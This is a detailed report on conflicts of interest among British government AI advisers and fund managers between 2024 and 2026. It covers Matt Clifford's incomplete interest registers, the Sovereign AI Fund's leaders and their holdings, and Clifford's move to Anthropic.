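Suppose ministers ask the same adviser whether to give all British AI start-ups free time on a public supercomputer. His own shares in AI start-ups are worth £2 million, and his part of EF's AI holdings is worth £8 million. If the policy raises the value of both by 3%, he gains £300,000.

| Condition | Hospital contract | Free computing for start-ups |
|---|---|---|
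| Take no part in procurement decisions | Keeps him out of the choice of supplier | Does not apply to the policy |
| Do not buy or sell AI holdings without consent | Prevents a purchase before the result | Prevents a purchase before the announcement |
| Give no advice to EF or its AI companies | Prevents help with the bid | Prevents help in preparing for the policy |
| Keep government information confidential | Protects the budget and the rival bids | Protects the plan until ministers announce it |
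| Leave discussions of matters in which he has a financial interest | Easy to follow | Would keep him out of much of his job |

Clifford receives the £300,000 without buying or selling shares or disclosing confidential information, so most of the conditions do not affect it. Only the duty to leave the discussion covers his advice.

That duty covers "matters in which you have a financial interest". The wording comes from the Cabinet Office's code for board members, who usually have an interest in only one or two agenda items and can leave the room while the others decide. Clifford's job was almost entirely about AI, so he could hardly have followed the duty literally and still done it. DSIT announced in *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* that he would advise on attracting leading entrepreneurs to Britain and strengthening the country's sovereign AI capability,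 and would also be an ambassador to leading AI companies.

DSIT and Clifford presumably understood "matters" more narrowly, perhaps as decisions about particular companies. But DSIT did not publish a definition, so outsiders cannot tell when he was supposed to recuse himself.

Many decisions fall between a single contract and a policy for the whole industry. Money for coding courses would go to a limited number of training providers, possibly including Code First Girls. Clifford could have stayed out of that discussion without much loss to the government. A tax break for people who invest in start-ups would be more awkward, because it would help thousands of investors but might be worth far more to him than to most of them. Special zones for data centres would mainly help the companies that build and run them, so his small investments elsewhere in AI would probably gain very little.

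DSIT could have asked how many companies each decision would help and how much of the benefit would go to Clifford's own holdings. He would then have stayed out of the discussion of coding courses but joined the one on the supercomputer. Ministers could also have consulted someone who owned no shares in AI companies about the supercomputer.

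## What reporters found outside the register, and Clifford's departure in 2025

DSIT left Clifford's seat on an investment fund's advisory board and EF's stakes in 449 companies out of the register it published for him. Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that investigates money and influence in British politics, reported the first omission in January 2025 and the second in March. According to the newsletter, Clifford had told the department about both, so leaving them out was DSIT's choice. In June he announced that he would step down as adviser because a relative was ill.

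### The seat at Hakluyt Capital

Former MI6 officers founded Hakluyt, a London advisory firm, in 1995. Its investment arm, Hakluyt Capital, raised more than $50 million (about £40 million) for its first fund. The backers included the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the billionaire Yuri Milner, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Firm Known for Discreet Advice Makes Move Into Silicon Valley* (2024). When Hakluyt announced that it had finished fundraising, it named Clifford as one of four members of a new advisory board, set up to work with the investment team and help support the fund's companies. Hakluyt offered those companies help with "tricky regulatory challenges" and with reaching "decision-makers at potential customers".

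Clifford joined the board in June 2024, before Labour came to power and asked him to review AI policy. His seat became awkward in July because the review covered regulation and public purchasing, and the fund was offering its companies help in much the same areas.

At least three of the seven companies Hakluyt named were AI businesses. Viz.ai makes software that speeds up the diagnosis of serious illnesses, and already had an NHS contract worth millions of pounds. Alethea helps companies deal with disinformation. Calypso AI sells tools for using large language models safely. Lakera did similar work, and DSIT had treated it as directly within the scope of Hogarth's job. Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board at the institute Hogarth chaired. DSIT could therefore hardly have thought the fund irrelevant to Clifford's public work, although an unpaid seat is a weaker interest than the shares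 Hogarth had to sell.

The fund also linked Clifford to Varun Chandra, who had co-founded it and led Hakluyt, and who became Starmer's business and investment adviser in July 2024. Chandra still had a stake in the fund, of unknown value, according to openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI*, published later that year. On 15 August he and Clifford co-chaired a meeting in Downing Street with the heads of major AI companies. A Downing Street source told openDemocracy that all interests had been declared and would become public in due course. Special advisers do not have to publish their meetings, so outsiders cannot easily learn what the two men discussed. The meeting created a perceived conflict of interest, but nothing published suggests that either man used it to help the fund.

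openDemocracy also mentioned Clifford's seat, so it was in the press months before he became the Prime Minister's adviser. Democracy for Sale took it further in January 2025 by asking DSIT why the register did not include it. DSIT replied that Clifford had left the firm. The newsletter pointed out that Hakluyt Capital's website still listed him, and Hakluyt then explained that he had stepped down that same week.

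DSIT's reply did not answer the question, though it may have been true when DSIT gave it. Clifford had held the seat throughout his review and still held it in October, when DSIT published his register.

The newsletter observed that Clifford had left just as it began asking questions. He also became the Prime Minister's adviser that week, under a letter that required the Permanent Secretary to agree to his outside roles. That would have been a good reason to give up a seat he was not using. Either the questions or the appointment could explain the timing, and neither Clifford nor Hakluyt gave a reason in the published replies.

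Clifford told the newsletter that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no advisory board meetings, and that he had not advised on any AI company. No published evidence contradicts him. He could have had money in the fund without being paid for the seat, but the fund is not among the six private funds that DSIT listed as his investments. Based on public information, his interest was probably non-financial. The government's code for board members also covers non-financial interests, because loyalty to a firm can affect someone's judgement even when they earn nothing from it.

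### Two official registers

The newsletter's headline, that Clifford "did not declare" the role, was misleading. He had told DSIT about it and the department had left it out, as the article explained lower down. The role had also been on another official website for six months.

ARIA, the research agency Clifford chaired, listed his seat at Hakluyt Capital in its register of 8 July 2024, two weeks before the AI review began. ARIA listed it again on 10 October, the same day DSIT published its first register for him, which omitted the seat. The early 2025 versions of the two registers had different gaps.

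| Interest | ARIA's register, January 2025 | DSIT's register, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory seat at Hakluyt Capital | Yes | No, though he had left by then |
| Advisory seat at Samos Investments | No | Yes |
| Seat on the board of Accurx | Yes | Yes |
| Shares in his own name | No, as a matter of policy | Yes, without values |
| Companies in which EF had stakes | No | No, apart from four in a separate partnership |

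ARIA left out interests of minimal value, and may have counted the Samos seat among them. DSIT's omission is harder to explain. Privacy could not have been the reason for leaving out the Hakluyt seat, because Hakluyt had announced it in a press release. DSIT was also responsible for ARIA, so its officials could easily have compared the two lists. An official may have judged an unpaid seat too minor to publish, or overlooked it. DSIT did not answer when the newsletter asked why it had left the interests out.

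Hakluyt and ARIA both published the seat, so readers can check the main facts about it without relying on the newsletter. ARIA had removed its listing by 11 April 2025, which fits the account of Clifford's exit in January. The newsletter is the main source for DSIT's replies and for the claim that Clifford had told the department about the seat. It cited no document for that claim, writing only "we understand". But DSIT's spokesperson told the newsletter that he had declared all relevant interests "in full", and the department did not accuse him of hiding this one.

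Ian Blackford, a former leader of the Scottish National Party in Westminster who sat on the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the decision not to publish everything a "failure of government". He was right to hold the government responsible, because the rules for direct appointees let the department decide what to publish. Clifford could still have asked DSIT to correct the page, or put a fuller list on his own website.

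MPs also took some interest in Hakluyt. In March 2025, Clark told one of them that DSIT had taken no staff on secondment from the firm since July 2024. That answer did not cover outside advisers who worked with Hakluyt, which was the issue in Clifford's case.

### Accurx and the NHS

Clifford's seat on the board of Accurx, which supplies software to the NHS, was public, but his financial interest in the company was not. Democracy for Sale found from Companies House filings that EF held a 12% stake in Accurx for him and other investors.

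DSIT listed Clifford as an Accurx director and described the post as "not remunerated". An investor can make far more from a rise in share value than from a director's fee, but a reader could easily have concluded from the entry that he gained nothing when the company sold more software. DSIT had published his holdings in four other companies through a partnership called EF3 Holdings, so it did not leave out every indirect holding.

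The size of Clifford's interest in Accurx is unclear, because the newsletter did not report how much of the 12% was his. The £27 million that the company had earned from the NHS was revenue, not profit. Although Clifford denied any part in health policy that touched on Accurx's work, his plan included advice on how public bodies should buy AI, which could affect NHS purchasing. But he wanted to make it easier for new suppliers to compete, so an established one such as Accurx might have lost business.

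### The list of 449 companies

In January 2025 DSIT refused to publish a full list of Clifford's interests. By mid-March Democracy for Sale had obtained one under the Freedom of Information Act. EF had stakes in 449 companies, including many in health technology and life sciences, and Clifford had dozens more holdings in his own name. DSIT's register named only 44 companies, about one in eleven of the total if EF's stakes and Clifford's own holdings didn't overlap.

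The count of 449 makes the problem look somewhat larger than it was. DSIT had named EF in the register, and anyone who knew what EF does would have expected it to own parts of hundreds of start-ups. Many of the stakes may also be worth little, because most of a venture firm's profit usually comes from a few successes. If an adviser had 400 stakes worth £1,000 each, 48 worth £20,000 each and one worth £5 million, the largest would make up nearly four-fifths of his £6.36 million total. Officials would learn more from the name and value of that stake than from the names of the other 448 companies.

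According to the newsletter, DSIT had kept EF's investments out of the register because they were "commercially sensitive". The department did not explain what harm disclosure might cause. EF often invests at a very early stage, when founders may not want competitors to know what they are building. A new company might also find it harder to attract customers if they learned that EF had sold its stake. EF's other owners had not taken public posts and might reasonably have wanted their business kept private.

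These reasons justify leaving out some names, but probably not all 449. British companies already report their shareholders to Companies House, where the newsletter found the Accurx stake. DSIT could have published the companies whose link with EF was already public and withheld the rest. It released the list about two months later, which suggests that the commercial harm was small or that officials had come to think the public interest outweighed it. Clifford had also consented in his letter of appointment to disclosure under the Act. The newsletter reported that neither he nor DSIT had yet responded to its questions about the list.

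DSIT could have been more open without naming any more companies. In Hogarth's register, it acknowledged that he had declared other financial interests, which it considered unrelated to his work and did not list, so readers knew the list was incomplete. In Clifford's register, DSIT wrote "None declared" under both "Business interests" and "Any other relevant interests". This suggests that Clifford had told the department about nothing else, but according to the newsletter, he had told it about hundreds of other companies. In February 2025, a month after Clifford had left Hakluyt Capital, DSIT also wrote "None declared" under his previous outside roles.

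Parliament also received incomplete information. Clark said in her answer of 21 January that Clifford's interests and mitigations were on GOV.UK, and an MP who took this literally would have stopped looking. The answer would have been accurate if she had added that the department had published only the interests it considered suitable.

George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, told Democracy for Sale that withholding hundreds of interests raised serious questions about whether DSIT was managing the conflicts robustly. The question is fair, but the list can't show how well officials managed the conflicts. Officials who knew about all 449 companies could have dealt with them properly in private, and publishing every name would not have ensured that they did. The National Audit Office had found that few departments checked whether people kept to agreed mitigations, which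 gave some reason to doubt any department's assurances.

The release also did little for people who rely on official websites, because DSIT did not add EF's companies to Clifford's register after disclosing them in March. According to DSIT's change log for the register, the last update was on 24 February 2025, to record the Faculty sale.

### Copyright and the Startup Coalition

Clifford drew the most heated criticism for advising the government to match the EU's rules on text and data mining, which largely leave it to copyright owners to object. A developer who copies protected books, music or pictures in Britain to train a commercial AI model generally needs the owners' permission. In December 2024, a month before Clifford's plan came out, the government proposed letting developers copy such works unless the owners objected.

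Among companies that train their own models, small ones might have gained the most relative to their size, since they can seldom afford to negotiate with thousands of owners. Writers and musicians feared that their work would be used without payment in products that competed with it, and doubted that owners could effectively object once copies had spread online.

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, led much of the opposition in Parliament. In her evidence to MPs, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, she described amendments that would keep the duty on AI companies to seek a licence and make web scrapers and general-purpose models linked to Britain obey the law. The Lords voted the amendments into the bill, but MPs later removed them.

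Kidron's objection to Clifford was about whose advice the government was hearing. ITPro quotes her telling the Guardian that "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit from a policy" you will hear that it is a great idea. She could make this point without showing that Clifford had acted for his own profit. Even if an investor sincerely believes that cheaper training data would help the country, ministers still need to hear from the people whose work developers want to copy. The same caution applies to Kidron, because she comes from an industry that wants to be paid for its work.

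Democracy for Sale identified a second way EF could influence the policy. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group that receives money from Google, supported the government's proposal. EF's chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the group's board, and EF part-owned at least eight companies involved in it. Official records showed that Labour ministers had met the group about once a month on average to discuss AI regulation and copyright.

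Eight companies is less than 2% of EF's portfolio, and a firm that backs start-ups would naturally have some links with a group that lobbies for them. Shinner's seat on the board matters more, because Clifford could follow every condition in his letter while a senior colleague at EF helped to run an organisation that was lobbying ministers on a subject covered by Clifford's plan. This does not show that the two men coordinated, and the group openly listed EF's support on its website. A spokesperson told the newsletter that it should "come as no shock" that an organisation representing start-ups regularly met ministers and officials.

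The group did not speak for every start-up. Its deputy executive director, Vinous Ali, gave evidence to two Commons committees on 4 February 2025, according to the transcript, *AI and Copyright*. On the same panel was James Smith, co-founder of Human Native AI, which ran a marketplace where owners could license their work to AI developers. His business depended on developers having to pay. Founders may therefore disagree about a change in the law, and an investor with shares in hundreds of start-ups might own some that would gain from it and others that would lose.

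Clifford's critics mostly accepted that policy needs people who have built companies. Founders know which rules delay a first sale and how hard it is to hire engineers from abroad, and few officials have learned either first-hand. One industry source told the newsletter that "of course" the government should involve entrepreneurs, but objected to it letting the head of a firm with so many AI investments write the policy and then accepting all his recommendations the day they came out. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, wanted the government to consult a wider range of experts.

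The source's complaint about copyright was a little unfair. The government had promised to take forward all 50 recommendations, but its detailed reply to the copyright one only pointed to the consultation it had already opened. Clifford had also interviewed people outside industry for his review, as his terms of reference required, but he alone decided what to recommend.

In 2024 the Financial Times reported complaints from other critics that Clifford had too much influence for someone unelected and was too concerned with AI safety, according to ITPro. One person found it "puzzling" that he had gone from running a safety summit to shaping the government's whole AI strategy. Others said he had access because he was "warm and personable" and knew how to work with politicians. If so, selling his shares would have done little to reduce his influence.

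### The resignation in June 2025

In June 2025 Clifford announced on LinkedIn that he would step back as the Prime Minister's adviser at the end of July, about halfway through his one-year term. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*, reports that he wanted to spend more time with "a sick family member". He added that the year had been very intense and that he needed to "rebalance a bit". UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* quotes him calling the job a "tour of duty" and promising to be ambitious in his remaining five weeks.

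The government gave the same explanation. A spokesperson told Sky News that Clifford was leaving for personal reasons, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025). Sky also reported that there was no policy disagreement and that he might return to advise the government later. The Stack reported that his reasons were "purely personal".

None of these accounts connects his departure with the stories about his investments. In *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, Hersey (2025) wrote that Clifford had mentioned his relative's illness to address speculation about why he was leaving, but Hersey did not link that speculation to his business interests. The newsletter's second story had appeared three months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that it caused him to leave. Clifford also stayed on as chair of ARIA,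 a public post in which he would still face questions about his interests, until September 2026, when he resigned over his new role at Anthropic. Without evidence of another cause, there is no good reason to doubt the one he gave.

Clifford left soon after the government had set aside £2 billion to carry out his plan. The Stack quoted Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, who said the resignation exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is". The government had relied heavily on one unpaid adviser who was supposed to work a day a week, and it had no successor ready to announce. It later chose Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, who would split her time between the Institute and Number 10. TechRound reported that she had worked on governance and policy at OpenAI between 2021 and 2023.

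Official registers remained out of date after Clifford's departure. ARIA still listed him as the Prime Minister's adviser on 9 January 2026, more than five months after he was due to leave, although it had promised to update its register every quarter. His entry also used the Institute's old name, while the entry for David Dalrymple, an ARIA programme director, used the new one, so apparently only Dalrymple's had been revised. DSIT's own page gave 12 January 2026 as the end of Clifford's term, so checking one register against the other would not have revealed that he was no longer advising the Prime Minister.

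## Investors in charge of the Sovereign AI Fund, 2025 to 2026

The Sovereign AI Fund, which began operating in April 2026, came from the last recommendation in Clifford's Action Plan, for a public unit that would invest in AI companies. Two venture investors took charge of it. James Wise, the chair, remained a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital. Suzanne Ashman, who runs the fund day to day, left her old firm but can still profit from three companies the fund has backed. In May, the government published a statement about her conflicts of interest that did not name any of her holdings. The public learned of them only in December, after officials attached the wrong documents to an email.

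### From a recommendation to a fund

DSIT did not mention buying shares when it agreed to set up the unit in January 2025, but by the end of the year it plainly intended to. On 20 November the Technology Secretary announced in a letter that Wise would chair the unit and that it would have almost £500 million (UK government, 2025). The unit opened as a venture fund on 16 April 2026, at a party in the London offices of Wayve, the self-driving car company. The fund, now called Sovereign AI, has grown since then and advertises more than £600 million on its website, with investments of £1 million to £10 million each.

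Besides money, the unit offers founders time on the country's fastest AI supercomputers, introductions to public buyers, and help to "navigate and shape" regulation, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. A peer complained in the Lords on 1 June that the chair had promised start-ups a guaranteed route to government contracts, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The Technology Secretary's letter of November 2025 committed up to £100 million to buying high-performance AI chips from British companies, once their chips are good enough. The state could therefore own shares in a chip start-up, provide its computing time and be its first customer.

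Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they do not choose the companies it invests in. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, explained the arrangement in a written answer of 22 May 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) reproduces. A government-owned company, British Technology Investments Ltd, makes the investments. Its board lets an Investment Committee, chaired by the managing partner, Ashman, decide on individual companies up to a set limit. The committee reports monthly to that board and to a Strategy Board that oversees the whole programme.

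### Why choosing companies is harder than giving advice

Clifford's advice could slightly raise the value of hundreds of companies. A public fund gives a few companies money that their competitors don't get, so someone with shares in a funded company can gain far more from a single decision.

The interests of the state and the shareholder also conflict more sharply than they did over the Action Plan. When the state buys shares, it wants a low price, while the existing shareholders want a high one so that they give up less of the company for the same money.

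A hypothetical start-up is raising £10 million from the state. If the two sides value its existing shares at £90 million, the state gets 10% of the company. If they value them at £190 million, it gets 5%. Some years later, a buyer pays £1 billion for the company, which has issued no more shares since the state invested.

| Agreed value of the existing shares | State's stake | State receives | Earlier shareholders receive |
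|---|---|---|---|
| £90 million | 10% | £100 million | £900 million |
| £190 million | 5% | £50 million | £950 million |

The higher price costs the state £50 million, which goes to the earlier shareholders. A venture fund that owned a fifth of their shares would get £10 million. If the fund's partners keep a fifth of the profit, they would receive £2 million, and a former partner entitled to a tenth of that would receive £200,000.

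The Sovereign AI Fund probably has less control over the price than this. It tells founders that it will match private investors' terms, and it has tended to join large funding rounds in which another investor can set the price. For example, its first investment was in Callosum, which makes software that sends AI tasks to the cheapest suitable models and chips. UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to 'redefine how humanity computes'* (2026) reports that the fund joined a $100 million round led by the venture firm Atomico. Plural, Ian Hogarth's firm, was another large participant. Nothing published suggests that Hogarth had any part in the state's decision, but an outsider might reasonably ask whether he did, because some of the fund's staff were to come from the AI Security Institute, which he chaired.

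An investor in public office can also gain from what he learns. Start-ups that apply for the fund's money, including those it turns down, have to show it accounts, customer lists and plans that would be useful to their competitors.

### The chair who stayed at Balderton

Wise has two government titles. In press releases he is chair of the unit. In the list of DSIT's appointees that Murray gave Parliament in December 2025, he is "Sovereign AI Champion", working ten days a year for a term from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. Clifford and other direct appointees are on the same list, so Wise was most likely appointed directly by ministers too. The second title fits the rules better, because direct appointees are not allowed to hold executive authority, which chairing a fund appears to involve.

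It is hard to tell how much say Wise has had over investments. At the launch, he told guests about a company the unit had only just come across. "On Monday, we met the founders," he said, and the unit did its checks on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). By "we", he may have meant the staff rather than himself. Ashman had not yet been announced as managing partner, and someone else must have approved the early deals. With ten days a year, Wise could not have worked closely on many of them.

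TechRound reported at the launch that he would chair the fund while remaining a partner at Balderton. This creates potential conflicts of interest. Balderton might own part of a company that applies to the fund, or part of that company's main competitor. It might also be considering an investment in a start-up whose plans the fund has seen. Recusal could deal with the first two fairly easily, since Balderton knows what it owns. The third is harder, because nobody can list in advance the companies a venture firm will want to invest in next year.

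DSIT does not appear to have published a register for Wise, so the public cannot see what he declared, whether he sold anything, or which decisions he agreed to stay out of. The department did publish the interests of some other appointees. *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025) appeared on 2 May, eight weeks after Willetts became chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office on 7 March 2025. Wise may well have agreed strict conditions in private. DSIT set fifteen for Clifford, who chose no companies, and it would be strange if it had set none for a working investor heading a public investment fund. Wise's listed term has run out, and it is unclear whether ministers renewed it.

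### A managing partner chosen by competition

Sovereign AI (2026) announced in May that Ashman would lead the fund. She had spent a decade in venture investing and had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude. Both belong to Phoenix Court, the group through which former DSIT board member Saul Klein invests. Her husband, Euan Blair, is the son of former Prime Minister Tony Blair and founded Multiverse, a training company that LocalGlobe has backed.

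MPs began asking about Ashman's appointment almost at once. One asked how DSIT had assessed her possible conflicts, including her "personal connections". Another question, which also appears on Parallel Parliament, was whether links to former senior politicians had influenced the choice. Narayan replied to both that over 60 people had applied, that the competition had five stages and lasted three months, and that Ashman was the strongest candidate on merit. Narayan added that it was a Civil Service appointment, so ministers had taken no part and had no power over the result. On 5 June, DSIT answered a further question about how it had chosen her (UK Parliament, 2026).

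Suzanne Ashman's appointment process is a good answer to the charge of favouritism. Civil servants and outside experts interviewed her, and the panel took up many references, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Clifford and probably Wise went through no similar process. As a civil servant, she can also do things that a direct appointee cannot, such as take charge of public money. Sovereign AI's job advertisement, *Managing Partner*, offered discretion over an operating budget of several million pounds.

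The answer on conflicts was much less detailed. Narayan told MPs that Ashman would stay out of decisions that might touch any "real or perceived conflicts", and that she had discussed the mitigations in detail with DSIT's Permanent Secretary and agreed them. The fund's own statement used almost the same words and, although its title includes the word "declaration", does not name any company, fund or relative.

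| | James Wise | Suzanne Ashman |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Chair, ten days a year | Managing partner and chair of the Investment Committee |
| How chosen | Probably by the minister directly | Open competition without ministers |
| Old firm | Still a partner at Balderton | Left LocalGlobe and Latitude, but keeps a share of profits |
| What the government published about conflicts | No register found | A general promise of recusal |

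DSIT broke no rule by publishing so little, because the government does not have to publish most civil servants' shareholdings. It is still rather odd that DSIT published forty-four of Clifford's holdings and none of Ashman's, since she went through a far more open selection and has far more power over individual companies. The Civil Service rules work reasonably well for an official who has a pension and perhaps a few shares in a supermarket. They can hardly have been written for someone who has spent ten years buying stakes in the companies she will now consider for public money.

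### CuspAI, Olix and a third company

Charlie Williamson's *Revealed* (2026), published by the news site the *Nerve* on 4 December, describes the investments Ashman kept. In October the *Nerve* had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask whether she had investments in AI companies. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which handled the request after DSIT's abolition, refused because finding the answer would cost too much. But it mistakenly attached her private financial disclosure to the refusal, and later asked the *Nerve* to delete it.

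Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement, dated 10 November 2026, lists "carried interest", the general partners' share of a fund's profit, in 17 fund vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude. Williamson compared the list with filings at Companies House and found that three of the 17 vehicles had invested in CuspAI or Olix, both of which the Sovereign AI Fund has also backed. Ashman has a direct personal investment in a third company that the fund supports.

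She therefore keeps a share of her old firm's profits, and the documents show that she told the department about it. She wrote that the value of her interests "depends on the performance of the underlying portfolios" and that she was still in professional contact with former colleagues and with founders they had backed. Having these interests is not misconduct, and the documents do not show that she used her post to help any of the three companies.

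CuspAI, based in Cambridge, builds AI models that design new materials. Olix designs chips for running AI models that other companies have already trained. Phoenix Court first invested in both companies in 2024, when Ashman was still a general partner there. It invested again in the summer of 2026, in the same rounds as the Sovereign AI Fund. Sovereign AI (2026) announced the fund's investment in CuspAI in July, as part of a $450 million round. The government announced the fund's investment in Olix on 30 July in the press release *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*.

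Both announcements came after Ashman's appointment, but neither gives the date of the decision. If the fund can decide in a few days, as Wise claimed, it probably chose both companies after her appointment. But large funding rounds can take months to negotiate, so the fund may have committed to one or both before she started work.

The fund also did not disclose whether Ashman stood aside. There are some signs that she did. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, speaks for it in both announcements instead of Ashman, and talks about her own first meeting with Olix's founder. But the head of ventures may usually speak about new investments. The press releases could have settled the question by naming the person who chaired the committee for each deal.

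Three connections are a lot for a fund that had bought shares in only five companies by the end of July, but LocalGlobe's focus helps explain them. It invests in British start-ups at a very early stage, so a public fund looking for the best young British AI companies will repeatedly come across ones that LocalGlobe has backed. Private investors with no connection to Ashman also wanted to buy into these companies. The state's money cannot have made much difference to CuspAI's funding either, since it made up about 3% of the round if the fund kept to its advertised maximum of £10 million.

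### What recusal can do in a fund

Recusal works better for an investment committee than it did for Clifford's job. The committee decides on one company at a time, so Ashman can leave the room when CuspAI comes up. But several decisions that are not about the three companies themselves also affect her interests.

The fund invested in Fractile, for example, in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile designs AI chips, has offices in London and Bristol, as Olix does, and could well compete with it for customers. Ashman's interest in Olix therefore gives her a reason to want Fractile to do badly. If her recusal covered only companies she had a stake in, she could have taken part in the decision. The fund still invested, so her interest in Olix evidently did not stop a likely competitor from getting public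 money.

The fund continues to help companies after buying their shares. It decides which companies get time on a public supercomputer, which founders meet a government buyer, and whether to invest again in the next round. Ashman would need to stay out of all these decisions for CuspAI, Olix and the third company. Her staff would make them instead, and may know that their boss has a financial interest in the companies. The National Audit Office had warned in 2024 that departments had little established process for dealing with this kind of influence by senior people outside a project.

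Ashman's statement lists fund vehicles, and Williamson needed company filings to work out what three of them owned. An official with one day to examine a start-up could easily miss that one of the vehicles has a stake in it. The fund could avoid this by checking each applicant against a list of every company in the 17 vehicles. The list would take some work to set up, though the fund may already have one.

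DSIT was stricter with Hogarth in one respect. He had to renounce any direct economic interest he held through Plural in companies within his Institute's scope, even though the Institute bought no shares. No similar condition for Ashman is public. The department could have asked her to give to charity any profit from companies the fund backed, or to cap it at the value on the day she was appointed, as it did with the shares Hogarth sold. Phoenix Court might not have agreed to rewrite its partnership terms, but she could have promised to hand over the money herself. A candidate might still have refused the job on those terms, and the fund wanted people with her experience.

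It is also unclear who now enforces the conditions. Ashman agreed them with DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and Burnham abolished the department two months later. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new Prime Minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government. BIST answered the *Nerve*'s request about Ashman, while the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Fractile. The November date on her statement may mean she had to make a fresh declaration to a new department.

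### Advisers from outside the venture business

Two other senior AI posts went to people who are not venture investors. In August 2025 Starmer chose Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, to succeed Clifford as his AI adviser. 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) describes her new job as helping the country to benefit from very powerful AI and prepare for its effects. She reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would become vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce.

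Leung had no investment firm to step back from, but she had worked at OpenAI, and AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares. In 2023 The Citizens asked DSIT whether Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee, still had a financial interest in the company. The same question applies to Leung. Because her Institute tests OpenAI's models, a single large holding in the company could matter more than forty small ones in start-ups. It is unclear whether the government has published her interests.

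Burnham made Lord Vallance chair of the AI Taskforce in July 2026. Vallance is a former government chief scientific adviser who earlier led research at the drug company GSK. The Cabinet Office asked the Taskforce to use AI to improve public services and the economy, and modelled it on the group that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Narayan, by then a minister who attends Cabinet, leads it politically. A civil servant, Ollie Ilott, runs it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It is unclear whether the Cabinet Office has published a separate list of interests for Vallance as chair. But as a member of the House of Lords, he must enter his relevant interests in a public register, which neither Clifford nor Hogarth had to do.

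Leung left as Downing Street adviser at the end of September. In October, Burnham was looking for a replacement, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The new adviser would work on AI's effect on jobs, especially those of new graduates, and advise him on the most advanced models and on AI in public services. No appointment had been reported by early December. The post is in the Downing Street policy unit, where many of the staff are special advisers. If Burnham appoints a special adviser, the government will have to publish that person's relevant interests every year.

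## Clifford's move to Anthropic and his resignation from ARIA in 2026

Matt Clifford took a full-time job at Anthropic in September 2026 and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public research agency. Officials had known about the job for a month and had privately agreed conditions with him. Five days after the news came out, he announced that he would leave ARIA. By then a senior MP had called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest". For his last two months at the agency, the government set conditions that were mostly stricter than those it had accepted when he planned to stay.

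### From 31 July to 6 November

Most of the dates come from a letter by Chris McDonald (2026), the minister for science, innovation and investment, to a Commons committee.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | The Interim Permanent Secretary agreed mitigations so that he could remain at ARIA |
| 2 September | The Anthropic job became public |
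| 4 September | Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister |
| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign |
| 7 September | He announced his decision, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary |
| 18 September | McDonald replied to Onwurah |
| 6 November | Clifford's agreed last day at ARIA |

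Clifford seems to have met his duty to tell the government before starting a new job. The officials heard about the job more than a month before the public did, most likely from Clifford himself, though McDonald did not write who told them. It is unclear when ministers found out, or whether any of them approved the arrangement.

Clifford's first term at ARIA ended in mid-August, two weeks after officials learned of the Anthropic job. Ministers had already reappointed him until 2030, but few people would have thought it odd if he had left after four years. Instead, officials worked out conditions that would let him begin the second term. They worked in BIST, a new department that had just taken over ARIA from DSIT and had only an interim Permanent Secretary.

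The public first learned from Anthropic, on 2 September, that conditions existed. The company told reporters that it had agreed the arrangement with ARIA and the business ministry (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). The government's own summary followed on 18 September, eleven days after Clifford announced his resignation.

### What the two jobs had to do with each other

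Clifford became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would report to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy team of about 70 people. Onwurah called the job a "global lobbying role". Describing the job, Clifford wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, and that people everywhere want a say in how their societies use it.

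His region includes Britain, so he would be chairing a British public body while representing an American company to the British government. Ministers might not know which of the two he was speaking for.

ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers. It held commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI companies, according to a report by the news site Sifted, summarised in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The price and purpose of the Anthropic licence are not public. If it only let staff use Claude for office work, it was probably worth very little to a company of Anthropic's size. Even so, the head of a public body should not normally work for one of its suppliers, because he might favour that supplier or pressure staff who want to switch to another.

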